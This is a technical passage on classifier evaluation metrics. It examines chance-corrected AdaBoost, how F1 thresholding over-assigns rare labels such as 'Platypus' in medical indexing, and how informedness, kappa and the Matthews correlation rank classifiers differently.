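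The same paper offers a remedy, AdaBoost.M2. The weak learner rates each label's plausibility for a case from 0 to 1, and the algorithm compares the correct label's rating with that of each wrong label. A weak learner that rates all labels alike has an error of exactly one half on this measure, however many classes there are. AdaBoost.M2 adjusts for the number of classes but not for their sizes, because with two classes it is equivalent to AdaBoost.M1.

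A later algorithm, SAMME, lowers the accuracy a weak learner must exceed from 1/2 to 1/K for K classes. Powers objects that after reweighting, chance accuracy may be far from 1/K. Mukherjee and Schapire had already proved a stronger result: a weak learner can satisfy SAMME's condition on every weighting and still be too weak for any boosting algorithm to guarantee a low training error. They also showed that AdaBoost.M1's condition is stricter than necessary, and that AdaBoost.M2's is neither too strict nor too weak. Cho and Libgober (2021), in *Iterative Weak Learnability and Multi-Class AdaBoost*, repair SAMME differently, by requiring the weak learner to beat chance on every subset of two or more labels.

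### Powers's correction

Powers changed only the score used in AdaBoost. He replaced accuracy with (k + 1)/2, where k is kappa or informedness, in both the vote weight and the stopping rule. This score is one half at chance and 1 for perfect decisions, which is the scale AdaBoost is designed for. With two classes and informedness, it is the same as balanced accuracy.

*A computationally and cognitively plausible model of supervised and unsupervised learning* (Powers, 2013) defines informedness for more than two classes as the average of TPR minus FPR, taking each label in turn as the positive class and weighting it by how often the classifier gives it. Suppose a stump divides the 26 letters perfectly into two groups of 13, and answers "A" for every letter in one group and "B" for every letter in the other. For both "A" and "B", the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 12/25, so the stump's informedness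 is 0.52, but its kappa is only 0.04.

| Weak classifier | Accuracy | (kappa + 1)/2 | (informedness + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative", 6% positive | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perfect two-way split of 26 letters | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Standard AdaBoost accepts the first of these classifiers, which does no better than chance, and rejects the second, a stump that narrows 26 letters down to 13. Correcting for chance with either kappa or informedness reverses both decisions, but the stump's vote is about 0.08 under kappa and 1.15 under informedness.

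A drawback of the correction is that the algorithm stops if the weak learner returns a constant answer, whereas the standard one would have rebalanced the classes and carried on. Powers expected some early stops of this kind.

### What the experiment found

Powers used twelve public datasets. Six involved recognising characters or speech sounds and had 10 to 26 classes. The other six covered various tasks, including two on thyroid disease. He boosted stumps for 260 rounds and full decision trees, which check many conditions in sequence, for 26 rounds. Each result is an average over two runs of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for a model trained on the other four fifths. The scores below are mean informedness over the twelve datasets.

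| | Stumps | Full trees |
|---|---|---|
| A single classifier, no boosting | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Boosted on accuracy | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Boosted on kappa | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Boosted on informedness | 0.71 | 0.92 |

For full trees, the choice of score hardly matters, because their accuracy exceeds one half on most weightings of the training examples, even with many classes. For stumps, boosting on accuracy was worse on average than not boosting, and boosting on informedness was clearly better. Boosting for 2,600 rounds instead of 260 brought no further gain.

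On eight of the twelve datasets, stumps boosted on accuracy have the same informedness as a single stump to two decimals, as one would expect if the algorithm had stopped in the first round and kept only its first stump. These eight datasets account for about three-fifths of the gap between 0.57 and 0.71, so most of the gap has little to do with accuracy being gamed. They show that an accuracy threshold of one half is too high when there are many classes, which Freund and Schapire already knew. Powers compared his corrected versions with AdaBoost.M1 and with MultiBoost, which combines AdaBoost with training on random resamples, but his results do not include AdaBoost.M2 or SAMME. It is therefore unclear whether chance correction does any better on these datasets than those earlier remedies.

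The dataset most relevant to gaming is "sick", where the task is to find patients with a thyroid condition. Its usual version, Quinlan's *sick* (2014) on OpenML, has 3,772 patients, of whom 231 (6.1%) are positive, so always answering "negative" would be 93.9% accurate. A single stump had an informedness of 0.86. Informedness fell to 0.77 when stumps were boosted on accuracy and to 0.81 with MultiBoost on accuracy, but stayed at 0.86 with boosting on kappa or informedness.

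Powers marked both accuracy-boosted results A and F, which in his key indicate a significant difference in direction between informedness and accuracy (A) or F1 (F). In his closing discussion, he explains that accuracy or F1 rose while the chance-corrected scores fell. So on this dataset, training on accuracy raised accuracy and lowered informedness. He left out the accuracies because he considered them not comparable between datasets, so the size of the rise is unknown.

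With 15 negatives for every positive, a drop in the FPR of more than about 0.6 percentage points is enough to raise accuracy despite a 0.09 loss of informedness. For example, a classifier that missed 25 more of the sick patients and raised 65 fewer false alarms would lose 0.09 of informedness and gain about one point of accuracy. The single stump raised enough false alarms for such a reduction, about 100 if one combines Powers's 0.86 with OpenML's figures for a stump on this dataset, an error rate of 3% and a kappa of 0.74. Powers's table has no AUC, so we can't tell whether the ensemble ranked the patients worse or only applied a stricter threshold for "sick".

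These figures are informedness, not the rescaled (k + 1)/2 that Powers used inside the algorithm. The iris dataset shows this. It has three equally common species of flower, and a single measurement separates one species from the other two. A stump that uses this measurement labels the first species correctly every time and gives one label to the other two, so its informedness is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67, which matches the table. The rescaled value would be 0.83. The multiclass values still need careful interpretation. On Isolet, a dataset of spoken letters with 26 classes, one stump has an informedness of 0.52, the same as a perfect two-way split would have, yet it must be wrong about more than nine letters in ten.

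### Where the correction failed

Powers also tried boosting naive Bayes, a classifier that combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. Boosting helped only on the vowel-sound dataset, where plain accuracy seemed to work best. On the printed letters, all the chance-corrected versions made the results slightly worse, though not significantly.

On "hypothyroid", the other thyroid dataset, every way of boosting stumps lowered informedness. It was 0.96 for a single stump, 0.89 after boosting on kappa, 0.84 after boosting on informedness, and 0.38 after boosting on accuracy. The last result has no A or F beside it, so accuracy presumably fell too, and this looks like a failure of training rather than a case of gaming. Powers doesn't explain the result or give the number of classes, which would help because versions of the dataset differ. MaRDI portal's *hypothyroid*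 (2014) has four classes and 3,772 cases, while Freund and Schapire used a version with two classes and 3,163 cases. The drop to 0.38 also distorts the averages. Without this dataset, boosting stumps on accuracy averages slightly higher than a single stump, at 0.59 against 0.57. Boosting on the chance-corrected scores still does better, averaging 0.65 for kappa and 0.70 for informedness.

The marks in Powers's table are awkward for his case. Across AdaBoost and MultiBoost, 14 results have an A or an F, and 11 of these come from boosting on a corrected score. Some imbalance is expected, because the table has more corrected results than uncorrected ones (84 against 60) and because accuracy-boosted stumps that stopped in the first round could not drift. But seven of the 11, including the 0.89 and the 0.84, are on "hypothyroid", which both methods did boost. Training on a chance-corrected score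 evidently did not prevent accuracy from rising while informedness fell.

Powers attributes this to the weak learners, which he calls a major deficiency of the work. His correction governed how much each stump or tree counted in the vote and when to stop, but training still selected the questions and labels in each stump or tree to maximise accuracy. A branch of a tree takes the majority label of the cases that reach it, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 however rare the positives are. The corrected algorithm can then only reduce that tree's vote or stop. Powers thinks this harms informedness more than kappa, because kappa follows accuracy more closely. He thinks this is why kappa sometimes did better in his results. The explanation is plausible, but he could not test it because he knew of no weak learner that maximised informedness.

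Nobody else appears to have replicated the experiment. The proposed explanation for the failures suggests a simple test that needs no new kind of learner. A researcher could give the two classes equal total weight before training each stump or tree, so that a learner that maximises accuracy also maximises balanced accuracy. Liu and colleagues did something similar with a different kind of model in their CT-scan experiment, where rebalancing the training data raised informedness but hardly changed AUC.

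## Maximising F1 when labels are rare: indexing medical articles

Many guides, including Google's machine learning course, recommend F1 over accuracy when classes are unequal in size. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) gives the usual reason, that F1 enforces a better balance between the rare class and the common one than the error rate does. Maximising F1 avoids the constant answer that beat Finley, which was to label everything negative. But labelling everything positive can still score a higher F1 than a classifier that does separate the classes.

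Suppose that 70% of cases are positive, and a classifier has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20. In 1,000 cases it finds 490 positives, misses 210 and raises 60 false alarms.

| | Classifier | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.784 | 0.824 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 70% |
| Informedness | 0.50 | 0 |

Here the better classifier scores higher on accuracy but not on F1. F1 also depends on which class the developer calls positive. If the 30% class is positive, the same decisions get an F1 of 0.64, and labelling everything positive gets only 0.46. So the usual advice is safer when the positive class is rare, as it is in most applications. The trouble with rare positives comes from the threshold that maximises F1.

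### Half the best F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure*, worked out which threshold maximises F1. Let a be the number of cases that are truly positive and c the number that the classifier labels positive. Then

F1 = 2TP/(a + c).

Now consider labelling one more case positive, when a well-calibrated model gives it a probability s. On average this adds 2s to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises the fraction only if 2s is greater than its current value. The extra label is therefore worth giving if s is above half the current F1. At the best achievable F1, which we can call F*, every case above F*/2 has the label and no case below it does, so the optimal threshold is F*/2. (This shortcut assumes a dataset large enough for averages to stand in for counts.)

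Lipton and colleagues also prove a version for scores that are not probabilities. The classifier should label cases with a given score positive if their ratio of positives to negatives is at least Gilbert's uncorrected ratio from 1884, TP/(TP + FP + FN), calculated at the optimum.

The threshold that maximises F1 is half of F*, the highest F1 the model can reach. F1 can't exceed 1, so this threshold is never above 0.5, the best threshold for accuracy. The less informative a model's probabilities are, the lower its F* and the threshold. The label a case gets therefore depends on the other cases in its batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% probability of being positive. If that is the highest probability in the batch, maximising F1 means labelling the case positive. If the batch is large and every other case has a probability of 50%, F* is about 2/3, the threshold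 is about 1/3, and the case is labelled negative.

The threshold also implies a weight for each kind of error. In *Optimizing F-Measures by Cost-Sensitive Classification*, Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet show that maximising F1 is equivalent to minimising a weighted total of errors, where each miss has weight 1 − F*/2, each false alarm has weight F*/2, and F* is the highest achievable F1. If F* is 0.9, one miss counts as much as 1.2 false alarms. If F* is 0.1, it counts as much as 19. The researchers note that people usually choose F1 when the problem suggests no natural ratio between the two weights. Maximising F1 still sets a ratio, which depends on how good the classifier is and not on how much harm the errors do.

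Labelling every case positive can give the best F1 even when a model provides a lot of information about the classes. This labelling has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the base rate. By the threshold rule, no other labelling does better if every case's probability of being positive is at least half that F1, or p/(1 + p), which is 41% at a base rate of 70%. Suppose that, at this base rate, a model sorts cases into one group that is 95% positive and another that is 42% positive. Labelling only the first group positive gives an informedness of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.817, while labelling every case positive gives an F1 of 0.824.

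When the model has no information, the constant answer always wins, whatever the base rate. The proof by Lipton and colleagues is short. If the model can't tell cases apart, it doesn't matter which c cases get the label, and on average a share p of them will be positive. The expected number of true positives is then pc, and since a and c are both fixed,

expected F1 = 2pc/(a + c).

The fraction c/(a + c) rises with c, so the expected F1 is highest when the classifier gives every case the label. At a base rate of 1%, this maximum is 0.0198, and labelling a random tenth of the cases gets 0.0182. A developer with a single label to predict would see that the classifier was useless in either case and drop it, but a useless classifier is much easier to overlook when there are thousands of labels.

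### "Platypus"

Medical articles carry subject labels from a controlled vocabulary called MeSH, and one article can have many. Lipton and colleagues predicted which of 26,853 MeSH labels applied to an article from the words in its title and abstract. They used linear regression, which is quick to train for so many labels. To speed up training further and prevent overfitting, they compressed the table of word counts into fewer dimensions. They warn that this compression can lose the signal of very rare words, which may be the only useful evidence for a rare subject.

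There are two common ways to combine F1 across labels. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all labels and calculates one F1 from the totals. (The macro-F1 in the helpline study averaged over the two classes of a single yes-or-no question, which is a different use of the name.)

When each label has its own threshold, maximising macro F1 means maximising F1 for each label separately. When Lipton and colleagues did this, their classifier assigned several very rare labels to more than a third of the test documents. The table shows three of these labels and two common ones. The last column shows how many false alarms count as much as one miss under Puthiya Parambath and colleagues' formula.

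| Label | Documents given the label | Best F1 | Threshold | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 | 1.2 |
| Adult | 1,063 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 1.9 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 | 13,000 |
| Penicillanic Acid | 1,064 | 0.00085 | 0.00043 | 2,300 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 | 4,300 |

"Platypus" was assigned to almost as many medical articles as "Adult". Its best F1 is 0.00047, close to the worst possible, so F1 does reflect how poor these labels are. But if a system never uses the label, its F1 is exactly 0. Using it therefore raises macro F1, the average over 26,853 labels, by about 0.00000002. Since nothing else in the score counts against the 980 labels, even a gain that small is enough to make using them the better choice for maximising macro F1.

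Averaging hides the problem because good scores on other labels make up for the bad ones. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels, one on half of the documents and one on a tenth. Giving both labels to every document gets F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for a macro F1 of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the rare label would raise this to 0.83, but perfect predictions on the common label would raise it only to 0.59. Rare labels therefore have more influence on macro F1, although each label has the same weight in the average. The system that scores 0.59 still gives the rare label to every document, which the average alone does not reveal. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, adds that people can adjust their idea of a good score when there is one label, but not when the score is an average over many.

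In the same example, the two averages reward opposite choices. Suppose the predictions for the common label are perfect and the classifier has no information about the rare one.

| Rare label given to | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Every document | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Giving every document the rare label, rather than none, raises macro F1 but lowers micro F1. When Lipton and colleagues set the thresholds to maximise micro F1 instead, they found nothing odd in the predictions. The best threshold for micro F1 is the same for every label, at half the highest achievable micro F1, and a label with a probability of 0.0002 falls far below it. The drawback is that, if a label is rare enough, predicting it perfectly gives almost the same micro F1 as never predicting it.

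### The same failure on other data

The problem also occurs outside the Platypus case, which involved one unusually crude model. In *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification*, Lin and Lin (2023) trained a linear classifier for each label on six datasets and compared ways of setting thresholds. Most labels are rare in two of the datasets. About 64% of the labels in EUR-Lex, a collection of legal documents, have fewer than ten positive examples, as do 89% of those in Wiki10-31K, a set of tagged Wikipedia pages. The scores below are F1 multiplied by 100.

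| Threshold | EUR-Lex macro | EUR-Lex micro | Wiki10-31K macro | Wiki10-31K micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 17.4 | 52.6 | 2.1 | 26.2 |
| Best F1 for each label | 27.1 | 21.8 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Best smoothed F1 | 28.7 | 56.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |

Choosing each label's threshold by F1 raised macro F1 on both datasets, but the false positives sharply lowered micro F1. For one Wiki10-31K label, the sample used to choose the threshold had two positive documents. The threshold with the highest F1 caught one of them, along with 1,419 negatives, for an F1 of 0.0014. The reason is again that F1 is zero without a true positive, so a threshold that catches one positive scores higher than a threshold that catches none, however many false positives it adds.

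To fix this, Lin and Lin add a constant to the top and the bottom of the F1 fraction before choosing the threshold. If both constants are 1, labelling nothing in this example scores 1/3 and the threshold with 1,419 false alarms scores 0.002, so the search no longer picks that threshold. Choosing thresholds by this smoothed F1 brought micro F1 back up and raised macro F1 further. Plain F1 was therefore not the best criterion even for raising macro F1 on new documents, and part of the failure was overfitting to a small sample. Lin and Lin had to choose the constants for all labels together, because micro F1 fell again when they chose them label by label.

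On the other four datasets, which have few or no rare labels, setting each threshold by plain F1 raised both macro and micro F1. The damage is specific to labels with very few examples or very little signal. *Detecting experimental techniques and selecting relevant documents for protein-protein interactions* reports the same damage in a system that labelled biomedical articles with experimental methods. Choosing each class's threshold by F1 slightly improved results on very small classes, but it produced many false positives and significantly lowered micro F1. The developers chose the thresholds by accuracy instead, which they found better balanced. With a second kind of model, the choice between F1 and accuracy made no difference.

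### The winner's curse

In practice, people usually choose a threshold by trying many of them on a sample with known answers. The one that scores best may have done so by luck, in which case it will do worse on new data. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. They show that F1 is particularly prone to it.

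Take a classifier that knows nothing, so that sorting N cases by score puts them in random order. Labelling everything positive gets an F1 of about 2p when positives are rare. Labelling only the top case usually gets zero, but with probability p that case happens to be positive, and the F1 is then about 2/(2 + pN). Lipton and colleagues show that the lucky threshold beats labelling everything if

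N < (1 − p)/p².

A search can also find a lucky threshold when the top case is negative. It can place the threshold just below the first positive, wherever that falls, and this beats labelling everything if the first positive is within roughly the first 1/p cases. When N is far below the limit, that happens in more than half of samples. Lin and Lin's threshold, with one hit and 1,419 false alarms, looks like one of these.

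The limit grows quickly as positives become rarer, from 9,900 cases at a base rate of 1% to about a million at 0.1% and about 100 million at 0.01%. For "Platypus" it would be about 18 million documents, if its base rate is 0.00023, as inferred from its best F1. When maximising accuracy instead, the chance of picking the wrong threshold falls exponentially with sample size, whatever the base rate. Lipton and colleagues simulated the search for the best F1 threshold, with 10,000 runs of a million cases at each base rate. As the base rate fell, the chosen thresholds went from labelling almost every case positive to labelling almost none positive.

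For an uninformative classifier, labelling almost nothing is arguably the better outcome. With a larger sample, the choice of threshold would no longer depend on luck, but the search would then find the threshold that truly maximises F1, which labels everything. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that more data brings back the first problem.

Developers differ in how seriously they take the risk. *RDE-DR*, on detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, describes choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set itself, so the reported scores may be partly luck. *A cost-sensitive random forest framework for ARP spoofing detection*, on attacks against networks of medical devices, tried 18 thresholds on separate validation data, ruled out any that missed more than 0.5% of attacks, and applied the chosen one once to unseen test data. The cap on misses also means that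 F1 alone doesn't decide the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* didn't search for a threshold because most of its datasets were small. It set the threshold midway between the base rate and 0.5.

### When F1 is a reasonable choice

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, lists seven flaws in F1 and concludes that there is always a better measure. He returns to the word "water", now assuming it is a noun 90% of the time. A parser that always labels it a noun has a TPR of 1 and a precision of 0.9 for nouns, so its F1 is 0.95. Versions of F1 that give more weight to precision or TPR don't help here, since any average of 1 and 0.9 is at least 0.9.

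Powers's objection to averaging F1 over labels applies directly to the medical labels. F1 divides the true positives by the average of a and c, which is not the size of any actual group of cases and changes with every classifier. Powers argues that averaging such ratios over labels has no clear meaning. He also objects that 1 − F1 does not behave like a proper distance, but this matters for clustering and hardly for choosing a classifier.

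*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) checked 32 measures for two properties, and F1 was the only one that had neither. The first property is being proper, as the Brier score is. The second is either describing statistical performance alone or taking due account of the consequences of errors.

The best case for F1 comes from search, the field it was designed for. Suppose that 10 pages in a million are relevant to a query. One search engine returns only those 10, and another returns them mixed with 990 irrelevant pages. Informedness is 1 for the first and 0.999 for the second, because 990 false alarms are a tiny share of the irrelevant pages. F1 is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second, which is much closer to how a user would judge them. F1 ignores true negatives, which is an advantage here because nobody benefits from the pages that a search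 engine rightly leaves out, and often nobody can count them. Powers accepts that F1 is "not unreasonable" if only one class is of interest.

Some tasks have no true negatives to count. Software that draws boxes around objects in a picture, for example, has no definite number of boxes that it correctly did not draw. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) treats detection as the case where true negatives have probability zero, and finds that F1 is then the best compromise between ranking systems by precision and ranking them by TPR. (Its full title adds that the best compromise is "rarely" F1.)

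Using F1 may also do little harm where true negatives matter. *Inclusion of obstacles in ground point classification in ALS data* (2026) compared programs that identify the ground in aerial laser scans, and the best programs and settings were largely the same whether measured by F1 or the Matthews correlation.

This defence applies to a single label or query whose F1 somebody looks at, but not to an average over thousands of labels, each with its own threshold. One way to discourage overuse of a label is to calculate F1 again with "label absent" as the positive class and average the two scores, as *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) does. Giving a label as rare as "Platypus" to a random third of the documents would then score about 0.4, while never using it would score about 0.5. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects that this average still depends on the base rate.

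Powers describes a simpler safeguard, which is to have the classifier give a label about as often as it truly occurs. Precision and TPR are then equal, and informedness, kappa and the Matthews correlation all equal (F1 − p)/(1 − p), so at a given base rate p they rank classifiers in the same order as F1. The classifier can no longer label everything positive, and it would give "Platypus" to about one of the test documents instead of 980.

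## Choosing a chance-corrected score: where informedness, kappa and Matthews correlation disagree

When classifiers do not give positive labels as often as positives occur, informedness, kappa and the Matthews correlation (MCC) may rank them in opposite orders. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 cases are positive, a base rate of 1%. Classifier A has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, while classifier B has a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.001. (These are new classifiers, not the A and B of the first worked example.)

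| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found | 900 | 500 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 99 |
| Precision | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 99.4% |
| Informedness | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| MCC | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Informedness ranks A first, while kappa and MCC rank B first by a wide margin. All three give 0 for guessing, so the need to correct for chance is no reason to prefer one ranking over the other.

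A and B could be the same model at two thresholds. A developer who tuned the threshold for kappa would then move from A to B and lose 400 of the 900 positives that A finds. B scores higher on kappa and MCC because most of the positive labels it withholds are wrong, and picking those out takes some information about the cases. Discarding half of A's positive labels at random instead raises accuracy from 90.0% to 94.5%, much as it did for Finley's forecasts, but lowers kappa from 0.137 to 0.126 and MCC from 0.26 to 0.18.

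### What a missed case costs

B misses 400 more positives than A but raises 9,801 fewer false alarms. A therefore does less harm than B only if a miss is more than 9,801/400, or about 24.5, times as harmful as a false alarm. (Always answering "negative" does the least harm if this ratio is below about 0.2, and always answering "positive" does the least if it is above 891.) The ratio can't be read from the table because it depends on what happens to the people or things that the classifier labels.

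Each score nevertheless implies a ratio between the weight of a miss and the weight of a false alarm. For informedness, as with Finley's forecasts, this ratio is the number of negatives per positive. Here it is 99, since one miss lowers the score by 1/1,000 and one false alarm lowers it by 1/99,000. That is well above 24.5, so informedness ranks A first. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, explains that this weighting assumes getting all the positives wrong is as bad as getting all the negatives wrong, so the weight of one error is inversely proportional to the size of its class. He defends this assumption as a default when nobody has supplied weights that contradict it.

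This default encourages over-warning, as it would have for tornado forecasts, because the ratio rises as events become rarer, even if each miss does no more harm. The ratio is 999 at a base rate of 0.1% and 9,999 at 0.01%.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, trained a lung-screening model to tell malignant nodules from benign ones on 679 nodules, about half of them malignant. It was right about 75% of the time, with similar error rates for the two classes, so its informedness was about 0.5. They point out that if only one nodule in a hundred or in ten thousand were malignant, almost one person in four would still be recalled for further examination. Informedness would remain about 0.5 in both cases, but about 3% of the recalls would be for malignant nodules at one in a hundred, and about 0.03% at one in ten thousand.

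### The case against kappa

Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, shows that the corrected scores share a numerator and differ only in what they divide it by. Let b be the share of cases that the classifier labels positive, and let c be the share that are true positives minus pb, the share expected by chance. Then

informedness = c/[p(1 − p)],

markedness = c/[b(1 − b)],

MCC = c/√[p(1 − p)b(1 − b)],

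kappa = 2c/[p(1 − b) + b(1 − p)].

Informedness is the only score whose denominator the classifier can't change. The other three denominators contain b, and when positives are rare, a classifier can make them smaller by labelling fewer cases positive. Classifier A labels 10.8% of cases positive and classifier B labels 0.6%, which is why B scores higher on kappa and MCC.

Jacob Cohen designed kappa to measure agreement between two human raters, neither of whom is treated as the standard. Powers tested it on classifiers that are given the correct answer for a fixed share of cases and guess the rest. With 80% of cases positive and 15% of the answers given, kappa was 0.15 when the guesses were positive 80% of the time, but only 0.08 when they were positive 20% of the time. Informedness was 0.15 both times, and MCC would fall only to 0.13. Powers concludes that "None of the symmetric Kappas designed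 for raters are suitable for classifiers." He objects less to MCC and recommends it for comparing two equally valid labellings.

A further objection to both scores is that the weight they give a miss, relative to a false alarm, depends on the classifier being scored. The next table shows how many extra false alarms would lower each score as much as one extra miss, for a small change to A or B.

| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
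|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Kappa | 12 | 2.2 |
| MCC | 23 | 1.4 |
| Informedness | 99 | 99 |

A developer who improves a classifier step by step to raise its MCC could start by treating a miss as 23 times as bad as a false alarm and end by treating the two as nearly equal. This is a defect because the harm of an error, such as a missed tumour, is unlikely to depend on how good the classifier is. F1 has the same defect.

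### The case for MCC

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, recommend MCC as the default score for all fields. They argue mainly that MCC is high only if four rates are all high: the success rates on positives and on negatives, and the shares of positive labels and of negative labels that are right. High informedness guarantees only three of these. When positives are rare, the exception is precision, the share of positive labels that are right. This is a fair criticism of A, because 92% of its positive labels are wrong.

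A good classifier can still have a low MCC, so the guarantee does not work in reverse. In an example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier finds 100 of the 101 positives and wrongly flags 5,000 of the 99,900 negatives, which gives an informedness of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.136. For a patient, a positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%, and a negative result lowers it to about one in 100,000. Chicco and colleagues accept that this classifier is well informed and could help to separate people who are almost certainly healthy from those who would benefit from more tests.

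In another of their examples, a classifier correctly labels all 90,000 positives but only one of 11 negatives. It barely differs from a rule that always predicts "positive", and its informedness is 0.09, but its MCC is 0.30. MCC therefore ranks it above the classifier that finds 100 of 101 patients.

They limit the recommendation to problems where positives and negatives matter equally, and where finding the true cases matters as much as making correct predictions. "Equally" can be read in two ways. Accuracy gives the right weights if each case matters equally, so that a miss is as bad as a false alarm, while informedness gives the right weights if each class matters equally as a whole. MCC's weighting usually falls between the two, at a point that depends on the classifier.

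Chicco and colleagues also compared four standard methods on gene data from 62 people, 40 of them with colon cancer. A decision tree ranked first on MCC, with 0.447, and a support vector machine ranked first on markedness. Naive Bayes ranked first on informedness, with 0.444, but last on MCC, with 0.408. The choice of score can therefore change which method ranks first on real data, but we can't tell from this dataset which ranking was right. Each test set had only about 12 people, and although the results are averages over ten runs, Chicco and colleagues did not account for the uncertainty in the rankings.

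### Dependence on the base rate

Chicco and colleagues make three exceptions, in which they prefer informedness:

- The base rate in the test data differs from the one in the population of interest.
- The classifiers were tested on different datasets.
- The question is how far a classifier is from random guessing.

These exceptions are common in practice. In many medical studies the researchers decide how many healthy people to include, so the base rate in the data has little to do with the base rate in the clinic. Published classifiers for the same disease also often come from different datasets. Chicco and colleagues describe one classifier that is right on 70% of each class and another that is right on 80%. If the weaker classifier's test data are 50% positive and the stronger one's are 5% positive, the weaker classifier gets the higher MCC, 0.4 compared with 0.3.

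MCC and kappa can also change their ranking of A and B when only the base rate changes. In the next table, each classifier's TPR and FPR stay fixed, so informedness stays at 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B.

| Base rate | MCC of A | MCC of B | Kappa of A | Kappa of B | A is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 24.5 false alarms |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 2.2 false alarms |
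| 20% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.0 false alarm |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 false alarms |

Informedness stays the same when the base rate changes, which helps when describing what a classifier can do but is a drawback when deciding which one to use, because the right choice depends on the base rate. Someone who considers a miss as bad as ten false alarms should use B at a base rate of 1% and A at 10%. They would choose A at both base rates if they went by informedness, which is wrong at 1%, and B at both if they went by MCC or kappa, which is wrong at 10%.

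Vickers and colleagues recommend informedness for comparing a model's performance across natural language processing tasks. They also argue that the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) gives too low a score to models that do well on some classes and badly on others. Their clearest evidence is from KVQA, a set of image-based questions that require outside knowledge. On questions that need one fact, a model scored 66.9% on accuracy and 64.6% on informedness, but only 10.8% on MCC.

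This result reflects averaging more than MCC itself. The 10.8% is a macro average over 5,336 possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one, just as rare medical labels did in macro F1. Informedness instead gives most weight to the answers the model gives most often. On KVQA's yes-or-no questions, where averaging makes no difference, informedness and MCC were both 89.7%.

Another result from Vickers and colleagues looks like an error. On WNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, their model had an accuracy of 56.3% and an informedness of −43.1%, which they interpret as showing that it did worse than guessing. But if TPR minus FPR is −0.431, the success rates on the two classes add up to 0.569, and accuracy can't exceed 0.569 times the share of the larger class. An accuracy of 56.3% would therefore require one class to make up about 99% of the questions,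 and random guessing would then have scored far more than the 51.8% they report. The explanation may be how they calculate informedness, since they warn that under their method a model that always gives the most common answer may not score zero.

### The best threshold for each target

Any of these targets can be turned into a threshold, if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Expected cost is the simplest. Suppose that a case has a probability s of being positive. Labelling it positive costs, on average, (1 − s) times the cost of a false alarm, and labelling it negative costs s times the cost of a miss. The positive label is cheaper if s is above

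cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, so its best probability threshold is one half. Informedness weights a miss (1 − p)/p times as heavily as a false alarm, where p is the base rate, so its best threshold is p.

The threshold for kappa is between these two. Kappa can be written as 2(TP/N − pb)/(p + b − 2pb). Giving a positive label to one more case with probability s adds 2(s − p) to the top for every 1 − 2p it adds to the bottom, so the label raises kappa only if s is above p + kappa × (1 − 2p)/2. At the highest achievable kappa, k, this threshold is equal to

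(1 − k) × p + k × ½.

It is a weighted average of the base rate and one half, and it moves towards one half as the classifier gets better. The same reasoning gives a threshold of p + m(1 − 2b)/2 for MCC, where m is markedness and b is the share labelled positive, both at the optimum. (For F1 it is half the best F1.)

These thresholds can be far apart. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann and Klar, 2024) simulates two normally distributed classes that a good model can separate with an AUC of 0.92. The next table shows the best threshold for each target at a base rate of 1%. The MCC figures come from the paper's simulation of 100,000 cases, and the others follow from the formulas. The last column gives the cost ratio at which the same threshold would minimise expected cost.

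| Target | Threshold | Positives found | Negatives wrongly flagged | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 10% | 0.05% | 1 |
| MCC | 0.17 | 32% | 0.6% | 5 |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 31% | 0.7% | 5 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 32% | 0.7% | 5 |
| Expected cost, if a miss costs 24.5 false alarms | 0.04 | 62% | 4.5% | 24.5 |
| Informedness | 0.01 | 84% | 16% | 99 |

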